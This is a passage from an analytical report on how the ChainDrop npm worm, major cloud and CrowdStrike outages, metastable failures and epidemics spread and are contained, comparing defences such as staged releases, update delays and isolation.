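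Even 444 is too high a count of the times the worm stole credentials. Three families of packages account for 293 of the 433 that it poisoned by itself, and 141 of those belong to one company, ServiceTitan. A single token with permission to publish all 141 could have been enough to poison them. Likhith puts the number of victim organisations at just over a dozen.

The largest figures are the least useful for judging harm. Aikido counts about two billion installs a month for the affected packages, and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) gives 1.3 billion. Both figures count normal downloads of all versions, nearly all from before the attack. People download keyv about 154 million times a week, or 15,000 times a minute. The poisoned version was the newest for about 100 minutes, in which keyv would normally have had about 1.5 million downloads. Most of those were probably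 clean, because a program built to use version 5 of a package doesn't normally accept version 6. Downloads also outnumber machines, since a busy build server may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

Researchers have found direct evidence of far fewer infections than downloads. StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public build runs from an eight-hour window for contact with the attackers' server. Excluding its own tests, it found ten runs that had made contact, all from a software project called Backstage, and no sign that Backstage had lost credentials. Unit 42 saw the worm run in ten separate environments. It also found 453 public collections of files, under five GitHub accounts, that matched the way the worm stores stolen data. Each company can observe only some systems, and StepSecurity's sample leaves out private build servers, where the valuable secrets are. The true number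 of infected machines is unknown, but nothing published suggests that it is close to the number of downloads.

### How well the registry contained ChainDrop

| Time on 4 August (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:35 | keyv 6.0.0 appears on npm |
| 10:17 | a public message warns of a worm |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing poisoned versions |
| about 11:15 | keyv goes back to its last clean version |
| 13:20 | end of the period in which StepSecurity counted new poisoned versions |
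| 18:10 | clean versions have replaced all 11 of the first packages, but at least two others are still poisoned |

The ChainDrop worm had to spread through npm, so once npm removed an infected version, nobody could download it from there again. Defenders never managed anything like this against Slammer or Code Red, which spread directly from one victim to the next. A registry's centralisation attracts attackers, but it also gives defenders one place to block a worm. ChainDrop still kept publishing for more than two and a half hours after the first removal, because tokens it had already stolen continued to work.

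Removing a package from npm also does nothing for machines that have already installed it. *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), from Sweden's national incident response team, CERT-SE, told organisations to change the secrets on affected systems and not to install or update npm packages until the owners had confirmed that their releases were clean. This is sensible advice, but organisations that follow it also stop receiving fixes through npm while they wait.

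Besides npm tokens, the worm looked for the keys to companies' cloud accounts, databases, password stores and AI coding tools. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server. The worm got the server's address from an Ethereum record that only the attackers could edit. Late on 4 August they changed the address, and Unit 42 soon saw traffic between the new address and victims on four continents. Removing the packages had largely stopped the worm from spreading through npm, but existing copies could still send out stolen data.

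Repair is slow because each of those keys may give access to another system. If a build server held 60 keys, its owner has to replace all 60, update every system that uses them, and check what an intruder did with each one before it was replaced. Anything the server built during the infection is also suspect. Microsoft (2026) had investigated another npm attack in July, in which the malicious code ran only when a program used the package. After ChainDrop, Microsoft recommended using a machine known to be clean to replace credentials, then rebuilding both the affected systems and the software they had produced.

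ChainDrop made this harder in two ways. It could add hidden settings files to a victim's source code, so that opening the project in a popular code editor would restart the worm without any package. It also carried a component that monitors a stolen GitHub token and runs the attackers' commands when the owner cancels it. Smith therefore warns victims not to begin by cancelling tokens from the infected machine. Unit 42 found that its sample contained the installer for this component but never used it. Disconnecting and cleaning the machine first is still an easy precaution, as long as it doesn't leave stolen keys working for days.

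### Why the worms keep coming back

A group called TeamPCP published Shai-Hulud's source code in May 2026 and invited others to modify it, so stopping one gang doesn't stop the worm. ChainDrop's attackers registered their server names on 22 May, more than ten weeks before they struck. Muncaster quotes Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep, who sees nothing new in ChainDrop's methods compared with the year before. If the same methods still work after a year, the slow spread of defences is a bigger problem than the attackers' inventiveness.

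npm's defences had improved a great deal by August. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced on 7 July that npm 12, a new version of the program that installs packages, would no longer run packages' installation scripts without permission. ChainDrop depended on such a script. But it arrived four weeks later, when many machines still had an older npm. People had a fix for the worm's favourite way in and hadn't installed it, as with so many worms before.

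GitHub had also scheduled a fix for the other gap. Datadog Security Labs found that ChainDrop's npm route used only tokens that allow publishing without two-factor authentication. GitHub expects that from around January 2027 those tokens will no longer be able to publish directly. It phases in such changes because thousands of projects use these tokens to publish automatically, and their releases would fail if the tokens suddenly stopped working.

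Malware scanning has helped less than one might expect of a check that happens before anyone can install a package. A week before ChainDrop, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan each new package this way, normally in about five minutes. It gave no date by which every package would be scanned, so ChainDrop may not be a fair test of scanning.

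*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September four packages passed the scan carrying a worm that researchers had fully documented in May. The worm was identical to the earlier copy, so its fingerprint was already public, and recognising a known file is the easiest task a scanner has.

New malware is harder to catch because false alarms delay legitimate releases. GitHub reports that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would hold up about 300 legitimate releases daily. GitHub therefore had a person confirm each detection before removing anything, but reviewers may not keep up with a worm that publishes hundreds of versions in an hour.

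Attackers have also adapted. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a September worm that spread in both npm and PyPI, the Python package registry, at the same time. It activated only when someone ran the poisoned code, so blocking installation scripts wouldn't have stopped it. *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) reports that ChainDrop returned in October in a package from the company Tensorlake, still using an installation script.

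### Rebuilding, waiting and removing tokens

Three further defences attack different parts of the problem, and none of them would have stopped all the attacks described here.

| Attack | Rebuild from the source code and compare | Wait three days before updating | Stop using long-lived tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | yes, but only the company had the code | no, it stayed hidden for months | no, the attackers controlled the build server |
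| XZ Utils | yes, but Linux makers built from the tampered release file | no, it stayed hidden for five weeks | no, the attacker was a maintainer |
| ChainDrop, first 11 packages | no, the worm was in the source code | yes | no, the attackers didn't need one |
| ChainDrop, other 433 packages | often | yes | yes, for most |

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same finished file. Independent people can then rebuild a program and compare results, so if an attacker tampers with one build server, its file won't match the others. Ordinary builds aren't reproducible because they record details such as the time of day or the name of a folder. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, has spent more than a decade removing such differences and can now reproduce most of its packages.

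Rebuilding software from its source code and comparing the result with the released version would have been a strong defence against the SolarWinds attack, because the source code was clean. It would also have exposed many of ChainDrop's copies, since Microsoft found that many malicious versions matched no change in the project's source code. But rebuilding keyv 6.0.0 would have reproduced the worm, because the worm was in the source code. Somebody still has to read the code, and malicious code can be hard to spot. Jia Tan hid most of the XZ backdoor in files that looked like test data.

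Waiting before installing updates is much simpler. By 18:10 on 4 August, less than nine hours after the first release, npm had removed nearly all of ChainDrop, so anyone who refused versions less than three days old would have avoided almost all of it. Since July, GitHub's updating tool Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes, because delaying those leaves known flaws open (GitHub, 2026). InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports an argument over whether delays or signatures protect people better. The evidence from ChainDrop favours delays, at least against fast worms, because the worst packages had valid signatures.

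Waiting to install updates gives security companies time to find malicious code before it spreads. These companies now examine new packages automatically, and StepSecurity says its system flagged ChainDrop's versions within minutes of publication. If everybody waits, nobody will be infected early enough to raise the alarm, but that would be serious only if victims made most of the discoveries. A delay does very little against an attacker who can hide from the companies for months. It also gives worm writers a reason to leave their code dormant for a week, though a scanner can still find dormant code.

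Delays also have to cover every way a project downloads packages. Backstage used a lockfile, a list of exact package versions, so that its builds would ignore new releases. But one of its tests created a new application that the lockfile didn't cover, downloaded the latest version of every package, and ran ChainDrop as a result.

Short-lived credentials are meant to stop attackers from using stolen tokens to spread malware. With trusted publishing, a project's build server proves its identity to the registry for each release and receives permission for that release only, so there is no permanent npm token to steal. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials the most important thing a project can do, and doing so would have prevented most of ChainDrop's spread. But keyv already used trusted publishing, and the attackers got around it by controlling the account that told the build server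 what to release. Malicious code running inside a build can also request the temporary permission itself, as ChainDrop was set up to do at OpenSearch.

npm therefore added staged publishing in May 2026, which holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) presents this as a way to ensure that a person is present at every release. A worm can't approve its own copies, so it can spread only as fast as it can fool people.

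Staged publishing needn't protect everyone to stop an outbreak. Suppose each stolen token leads to the theft of five more before npm reacts. If four fifths of publishers required approval for each release, each theft would lead to only one more on average, and any wider use would make the worm die out, much as vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everyone. But projects have to opt in, and few volunteers want an extra step. Staged publishing also assumes that the person who approves the release is honest, and at XZ Utils that person would have been Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor.

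## Whether shared cloud services let one fault spread

An update can do worldwide damage even if nobody has tampered with it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, more than twelve times as many as NotPetya infected. Checking the file's origin wouldn't have prevented the crashes, because the file did come from CrowdStrike.

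### A repair that needed hands on each machine

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of a break-in. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can observe almost everything, and it starts early so that malware can't start first. But a crash in the kernel takes down the whole machine.

Between new versions of the program, CrowdStrike sends out small data files that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked for the missing value. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there. The program read past the end of its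 list, into memory it shouldn't have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file because the check assumed the code would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were unaffected. The correction could be copied at almost no cost, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't download it because they crashed again every time they started.

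Somebody therefore had to go to the affected computers. Microsoft's *KB5042421* instructs users to hold down the power button for ten seconds, then go through several menus to reach a restricted "safe mode". It warns that they may have to type in a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Microsoft also released a repair tool that ran from a USB drive, which a person had to plug into each computer. Some computers recovered without these repairs. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* told staff that a computer might stay up long enough to fetch the fix if they restarted it as many as 15 to 20 times. If each of the 8.5 million machines had taken 15 minutes of somebody's time, the total would have been about a thousand years of full-time work.

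About 99% of the affected program's installations were back online by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after eleven days.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty update hit less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were much larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and customers unable to use banks or healthcare. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet scans to look for hospital services that had stopped responding, and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most services were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48. The count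 is approximate because scans can't detect a crashed computer beside a hospital bed and can pick up services that failed for other reasons. It also doesn't measure harm to patients.

### How one empty record stopped a region

CrowdStrike's customers owned the computers that crashed, but many organisations now rent theirs from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS groups its data centres into regions and runs them largely separately, so that a fault in one should leave the others working. On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS services failed for more than 14 hours in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region.

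Cloud engineers distinguish the data plane, which does the customers' work, from the control plane, which starts machines, connects them to the network and checks which ones are healthy. If the control plane fails, machines that are already running can keep working, but customers can't start new ones.

The outage began with the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numeric address of a machine. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the address of DynamoDB, a database service, disappeared from DNS. DynamoDB runs on a large and changing set of machines, so AWS updates its DNS records automatically. One program, the Planner, keeps writing new lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. The copies run in separate places so that the work continues if one breaks.

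That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, that was no longer true. Another Enactor had applied a much newer list and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one, and the clean-up then deleted that list because it was old. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region with an empty record at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The fault was a race condition, which appears only when two processes act in an unlucky order. The automation couldn't repair the record, so people had to do it manually.

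AWS engineers found the problem within 50 minutes. By 1:15 am they had restored some internal services' access to DynamoDB and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. Some of the tools for repairing AWS relied on the part of AWS that had broken, which made this a circular dependency. The DNS records were restored at 2:25 am, and customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40.

Much of the region still didn't work, because EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, had failed in the meantime. EC2 keeps a "lease" on each physical server and renews it through a check every few minutes, and those checks needed DynamoDB. Customers' existing virtual computers kept running, but AWS could no longer start new ones as the leases ran out.

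When DynamoDB returned, the control plane tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that managed the leases, which emptied their queues. All the leases had been renewed by 5:28 am.

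The new computers then had to wait for their network settings, which were also backlogged. Load balancers, which share out a website's visitors among its computers, tested some of the new computers before their settings arrived. The tests failed, so the load balancers removed those computers from service, then put them back when a later test succeeded. This switching overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic safety measure that took still more computers out of service, including healthy ones. Engineers turned the safety measure off at 9:36 am, and nearly everything was normal by 2:20 pm.

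The boundary between regions limited the damage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use the copies. But there were a few hidden dependencies between regions. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half because a defect sent part of the login process through Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then received invalid account data and stopped legitimate customers from reporting problems.

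heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours, along with Amazon's own music and video streaming. People telephoning companies that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

### Failures that outlast their cause

AWS had removed the original fault by 2:40 am, yet the outage lasted more than eleven hours longer. Researchers call this kind of breakdown a metastable failure, and *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for it. A shock, such as a burst of traffic or a loss of machines, pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the shock has passed. AWS's report uses the phrase "congestive collapse", but the lease queue meets the definition because it kept refilling itself after the database was working again.

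The most familiar feedback loop is a retry storm. Programs normally repeat a request that gets no answer, which is sensible if the first one got lost but makes things worse if the server is already too busy. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second on average and normally receives 9.5. The program sending them waits 9 seconds for an answer and then retries up to three times.

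Simulated traffic rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and a queue formed. Once more than about 90 requests are waiting, a new one has to wait longer than 9 seconds, so the sender gives up and tries again. The server then spends its time answering requests that nobody is waiting for. If every request timed out, retries would turn 9.5 requests a second into 38. Ten minutes after the simulated traffic returned to normal, the queue was still full and the server was doing almost no useful work. Turning away some new requests let it recover quickly.

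Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern. They found about 20 cases, including at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Retries kept more than half of the failures going, and engineers had to reduce the load directly to end more than half. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. The researchers had to judge from incomplete accounts, and companies write public reports mainly about serious incidents, so these figures don't show how common metastable failures are among all faults.

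Companies accept the risk because the design saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, deals with 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. The owner saves the cost of a database ten times the size. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

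These failures can happen even when each component responds sensibly. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) traces them to components that disturb one another as they act to stabilise themselves. AWS's load balancers, for example, correctly removed computers that didn't respond, but this helped bring down the system that tested those computers. Answering first-time requests before repeated ones can keep a server from collapsing in a retry storm, as can making programs wait longer after each failure before they retry.

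Such remedies are easy to apply once somebody knows where the loop is. Finding it in advance is difficult, because a large service has too many combinations of settings and traffic to test. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues are developing mathematical models to narrow the search (*Analyzing Metastable Failures*, 2025). Several of these researchers work for AWS, and they say existing protections already prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures. That is plausible, since failures that the protections stop don't make the news, but it is much less reassuring about the worst case.

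Metastable failures also matter for deliberate attacks. Brooker (2021) quotes the view of Bronson and colleagues that the feedback loop is the real root cause, because many different triggers can start it. A few minutes of attack traffic in the right place could therefore be enough to cause a ten-hour outage, because the service's own retries would keep it overloaded after the attack stopped.

### A bad file in every data centre

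Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. It passes pages along, absorbs attacks and tries to tell people from bots. On 18 November 2025 it began returning error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable. An automatic query that relied on the old permissions then returned many entries twice, so the file it produced, a list of traits for recognising bots, grew beyond the limit of 200 entries. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network. The software that handles traffic could not accept a list that long and had no instructions for continuing without it, so it stopped.

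Cloudflare had written this software in Rust, and Rust programs often stop when something is wrong. Stopping is better than letting an intruder take over a phone, but it is still a disaster for a company that carries the traffic of thousands of websites.

Cloudflare's team initially suspected a very large attack because the symptoms were confusing. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and engineers were changing the database gradually, so at first some of the files were good and some were bad. As a result, websites recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down.

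At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by routing some services around the failing software. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had restored most traffic by 14:30 using an older file. A rush of delayed logins and retries then overloaded Cloudflare's customer control panel for most of an hour. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

CyberInsider (2025) reports that the Cloudflare outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including the social network X. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, saw many of Cloudflare's customers start returning errors within minutes. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software got no error pages, but their bot scores were wrong, so websites that block bots may have turned away real people. Running two versions limited the damage, although Cloudflare hadn't kept the old one for that purpose.

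Many customers couldn't easily switch away from Cloudflare. Those who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings because the login page used Cloudflare's own bot check, which was also down. Customers who bypassed Cloudflare also lost its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

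| Outage | Trigger | Time to remove the trigger | Time to recover | What slowed the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | a rule with one field too many | 78 minutes | eleven days for about 99% of machines | people had to visit many machines |
| AWS, October 2025 | an empty DNS record | 2 hours 37 minutes | about 14½ hours | queues that refilled themselves |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | an oversized file | about 3 hours | under 6 hours | delayed logins and restarts |

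CrowdStrike was the fastest to remove the trigger of its outage, but by far the slowest to recover. AWS and Cloudflare controlled the failed machines and could repair them remotely. Centralisation spreads a fault widely, but it can also make repair much quicker.

### Updating everyone at once or in stages

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company didn't do this with its data files, because it used them to respond quickly to new attacks. Cloudflare sent out its list of bot traits every few minutes for the same reason. Both companies treated data as less dangerous than code, but unexpected data can crash a program just as badly as a faulty instruction can.

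In a staged release, a small group of machines gets the update first, and a larger group follows if those machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the machines and waited ten minutes, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the last machines to get an update stay exposed for longer to whatever it protects against.

Whether to test updates on a few machines first depends on how many crashes this prevents, how many break-ins the delay allows, and how much harm each does. As an invented example, suppose a company sends 1,000 updates a year to 10 million machines, and one update crashes every machine that receives it. Sending every update to all machines at once causes 10 million crashes a year. Testing on 1% of machines first cuts that to 100,000. Suppose the delay also lets attackers into one machine in a million per update, or 10,000 machines a year.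 Testing first then prevents 9.9 million crashes but allows 10,000 break-ins, so it is the better policy unless a break-in does about a thousand times as much harm as a crash.

Either a break-in or a faulty update can do more harm. A stolen customer database can easily cost a thousand times as much as a laptop that needs restarting, but a crashed computer in an operating theatre may be worse than most break-ins. If criminals are already using the flaw that an update fixes, the software maker may do best to shorten the stages of its release from days to minutes. Even a few minutes would have exposed CrowdStrike's bad file, because it crashed machines almost immediately.

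CrowdStrike now releases its data files in stages too and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Cloudflare was slower to change and had a second outage on 5 December 2025, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) then announced a plan with the slogan "Fail Small". Cloudflare has since built a system that by default releases settings and data files gradually, monitors the effects and automatically withdraws faulty releases.

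Staging can't catch every fault, because a defect can pass through every stage of a release and cause an outage months later. The mismatch between 20 and 21 fields had been present since February 2024, and four earlier rules of the same type had worked without problems. AWS's race condition caused a failure only because one program was unusually slow at a critical moment.

### The outages of November 2026

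On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software, failed around the world. Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows servers that direct traffic to its email service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the defect arrived with an update in July and that the outage affected 74 countries.

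Three ordinary conditions that would have been harmless without the defect exposed it. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers available, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams chat program onto the same servers, and North America was at its busiest. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that a company executive called the result a "cascading failure". Email was down for almost 24 hours, but Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that no mail was lost.

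In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe outages at several other large organisations in the same few days. They date the start of Microsoft's outage to 11 November, a day earlier than Microsoft does in its own report.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft | email and office tools failed worldwide | hidden defect in an earlier update |
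| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | no departures nationwide for over four hours | malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | payments arrived late | software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | the App Store and Apple Music were disrupted | internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | a classified network went offline | maintenance, specifically patching |

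So many failures in a week made people suspect a coordinated attack. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other hostile groups had caused them, and the companies said much the same. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that as a separate incident. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, also believes the outages weren't attacks.

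The stated causes differ enough that a common cause is unlikely. Microsoft has given by far the most detail, so outsiders can't check the other explanations nearly as well. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, because large organisations often have outages, and after the first two or three, reporters probably covered some they would otherwise have ignored.

AI's role seems to have been small and indirect. Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI or AI agents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's outage occurred because some systems failed to restart properly after urgent patching of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP. If AI keeps adding to the number of urgent patches, organisations will have to risk such outages more often.

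### Relying on a few large providers

After the AWS outage, engineers debated whether companies should spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud altogether, according to InfoQ. A company that left would avoid AWS's mistakes but could still make its own. A large provider can employ specialists day and night, install patches without waiting for each customer, and learn from faults across millions of machines, while a small company may have only one person looking after its computers part-time.

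The evidence that large providers are safer is mostly indirect. The security records of large and small companies have diverged, which fits the idea, but this isn't a comparison of the same companies before and after they moved to the cloud. Customers can also make a secure service unsafe, for example by leaving a database open to everyone.

Even if a cloud provider is much more reliable than companies' own computers, sharing it means people have to prepare for many companies failing at once. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own computers and each is down for 10 hours a year at random times. Together they lose 10,000 hours, but on average only about one of them is down at any moment. If they all move to a provider that is down for 2 hours a year, they lose only 2,000 hours in total, but all 1,000 are down at the same time.

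Most of the companies should probably make that move, because each of them gains eight hours a year. The effect on society depends on whether they can stand in for one another. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, but if a third of the country's hospitals have trouble on the same morning, as they did after the CrowdStrike update, there may be nowhere better to go. A single hospital has little reason to help prevent this by choosing a less common supplier, since doing so costs it money and mostly protects other hospitals' patients.

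Using two providers protects a company best when their failures are independent. If each is down 0.1% of the time, both will then be down together for only about 30 seconds a year. But the providers may share a supplier, and a hidden dependency can make the backup useless, as happened to Redshift customers in other regions. The company also has to pay for a second system and practise switching to it. If thousands of companies switched at once, the second provider might not have enough capacity.

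This expense is easiest to justify for services whose failure could kill people. Others can often use something simpler, such as a copy of essential records that staff can read offline. Providers can do much to limit the spread of faults by keeping regions separate and making sure that their repair tools and login pages don't depend on the services people use them to repair or reach. A shared system can also help. After its outage, AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation in every region until engineers had fixed it, which protected all its customers without requiring them to install a patch.

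## How containment in the physical world compares

A worm or a faulty file can reach computers all over the world in minutes, but their owners usually have them working again within days or weeks. Physical harm mostly travels more slowly, and some of it is permanent. To compare the two, we need to know how fast a harm spreads, what slows it without human intervention, how well people can repair the damage, and how bad the worst case could be. Disease is the hardest physical harm to contain, because a pathogen copies itself as a worm does.

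### How fast harm travels

*Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021) compares immune systems with computer security and notes that a biological virus needs at least several hours to get halfway around the world, while malware can arrive almost instantly. Growth rates differ even more. In March 2020, Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days in many countries, which is about 30,000 times as long as the 8.5 seconds the Slammer worm took to double.

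At that rate, a government that discovered a thousand infections had about ten days before it faced ten thousand. That is enough time for ministers to meet, argue and close schools, whereas Slammer grew tenfold in 28 seconds.

The extra time helps only if the defence is also fast enough, and vaccines are slow. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and the company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. But the first person to get a fully tested vaccine outside a trial, a 90-year-old British woman, received it on 8 December 2020, 343 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak. (China and Russia had begun vaccinating some people earlier, before the final trials were complete.)

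Two days would be quick even for a software patch. Testing and manufacturing took most of the other eleven months. Testing a vaccine takes longer than testing a patch because a bad vaccine can kill people, and doctors can't remove it once they have injected it. Distribution took even longer, and at the end of 2021 about nine in ten people in low-income countries hadn't received a dose.

The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years. The figure includes people who died because hospitals were too full to treat them.

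### Why SARS and smallpox could be stopped

SARS, caused by a close relative of the Covid-19 virus, infected about 8,100 people in 2003 and killed 774 of them. It reached more than two dozen countries, yet health workers ended the outbreak by July without a vaccine. They isolated patients, then traced and quarantined the people those patients had met.

Epidemiologists at Imperial College London published a simple way to see why this works for some diseases in 2004. Let R0 be the number of people an average patient infects when nobody takes precautions, and θ the share of those infections that happen before the patient has symptoms. If health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms begin, each patient infects on average

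R = R0 × θ

other people, and the outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. For SARS, R0 was about 3 and θ at most about 0.1, so R was 0.3. For Covid-19, an early estimate put θ at 0.44. With an R0 of 2.5, that gives R = 1.1, so the outbreak would have kept growing even if every patient had gone into isolation at the first cough. Both Covid-19 figures are uncertain, and tracing contacts can catch some people before they have symptoms. But real isolation is always late and incomplete, and only SARS left much room for that.

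A later version of *Challenges in cybersecurity* explains that in some respiratory infections, including Covid-19, the immune reactions that cause symptoms start after the patient has begun to shed virus. Computer intrusions also vary in how soon victims notice them. NotPetya's victims knew about it within an hour, whereas the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for almost nine months.

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO began an intensive campaign against it in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus had no animal host, and nearly every patient had an obvious rash. The vaccine tolerated heat, protected people for years after one dose, and often worked even when given a few days after exposure. Health workers could therefore find each case and vaccinate everyone around it, without having to reach the whole population.

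Smallpox was unusually easy to contain, yet eradicating it took 181 years from Edward Jenner's first vaccination in 1796 and required the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate during the Cold War. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about catastrophes put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions that investigate and neutralise threats. Smallpox supports the point about institutions, since the vaccine had existed for generations before governments organised its use worldwide.

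Other successes need constant upkeep, whereas a patched computer doesn't need the same flaw fixed again. Pandora Report (2025) describes how the United States eradicated the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living animals, in the 1960s and 1970s by releasing millions of sterilised males from planes. The fly has since spread back towards the country. In 2025 the only plant still producing sterile flies, in Panama, couldn't produce nearly enough.

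### Barriers that nobody had to build

Distance protects most people from most physical harm. Travellers can carry pathogens across long distances, but pathogens face other barriers. A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favours milder strains. Schrom and colleagues note exceptions such as Ebola, which can spread from the dead. People also have different immune genes, so a pathogen that evades one person's defences may not evade another's.

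Computers have much less of this natural variety, because almost all of them use one of a few operating systems and chip designs. Engineers have had to add variety artificially. Most operating systems now place each program's memory at random addresses, so an exploit that relies on something being at a particular address will usually fail.

Someone who designs a pathogen doesn't have to follow natural selection, and could try to make it both lethal and slow to cause symptoms. The main barrier is the difficulty of doing this. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, finds that terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly attempted biological attacks but had little success, because the weapons are so complex to make and use. In 1993, for example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

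This barrier may be getting weaker. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the common view that amateurs can't make biological weapons because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. They think AI models can put much of the necessary know-how into words. His success with explosives is limited evidence about viruses, which must be kept alive and are harder to test, but it shows that a determined amateur can learn more than experts might expect.

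Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, are studying how AI agents lower the expertise needed to build a bioweapon. The lead author of their August report thinks AI hasn't yet crossed the most dangerous thresholds. One proposed safeguard is to let only legitimate scientists use the biological datasets that would help an attacker most. This would limit access much as scarce materials do, but less reliably, because anyone who obtains a dataset can easily copy it.

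### What people can repair

A vaccine, like a software patch, mostly prevents future infections. Administrators can restore an infected computer from a saved copy, but doctors have no such copy of a patient and can't reverse a death.

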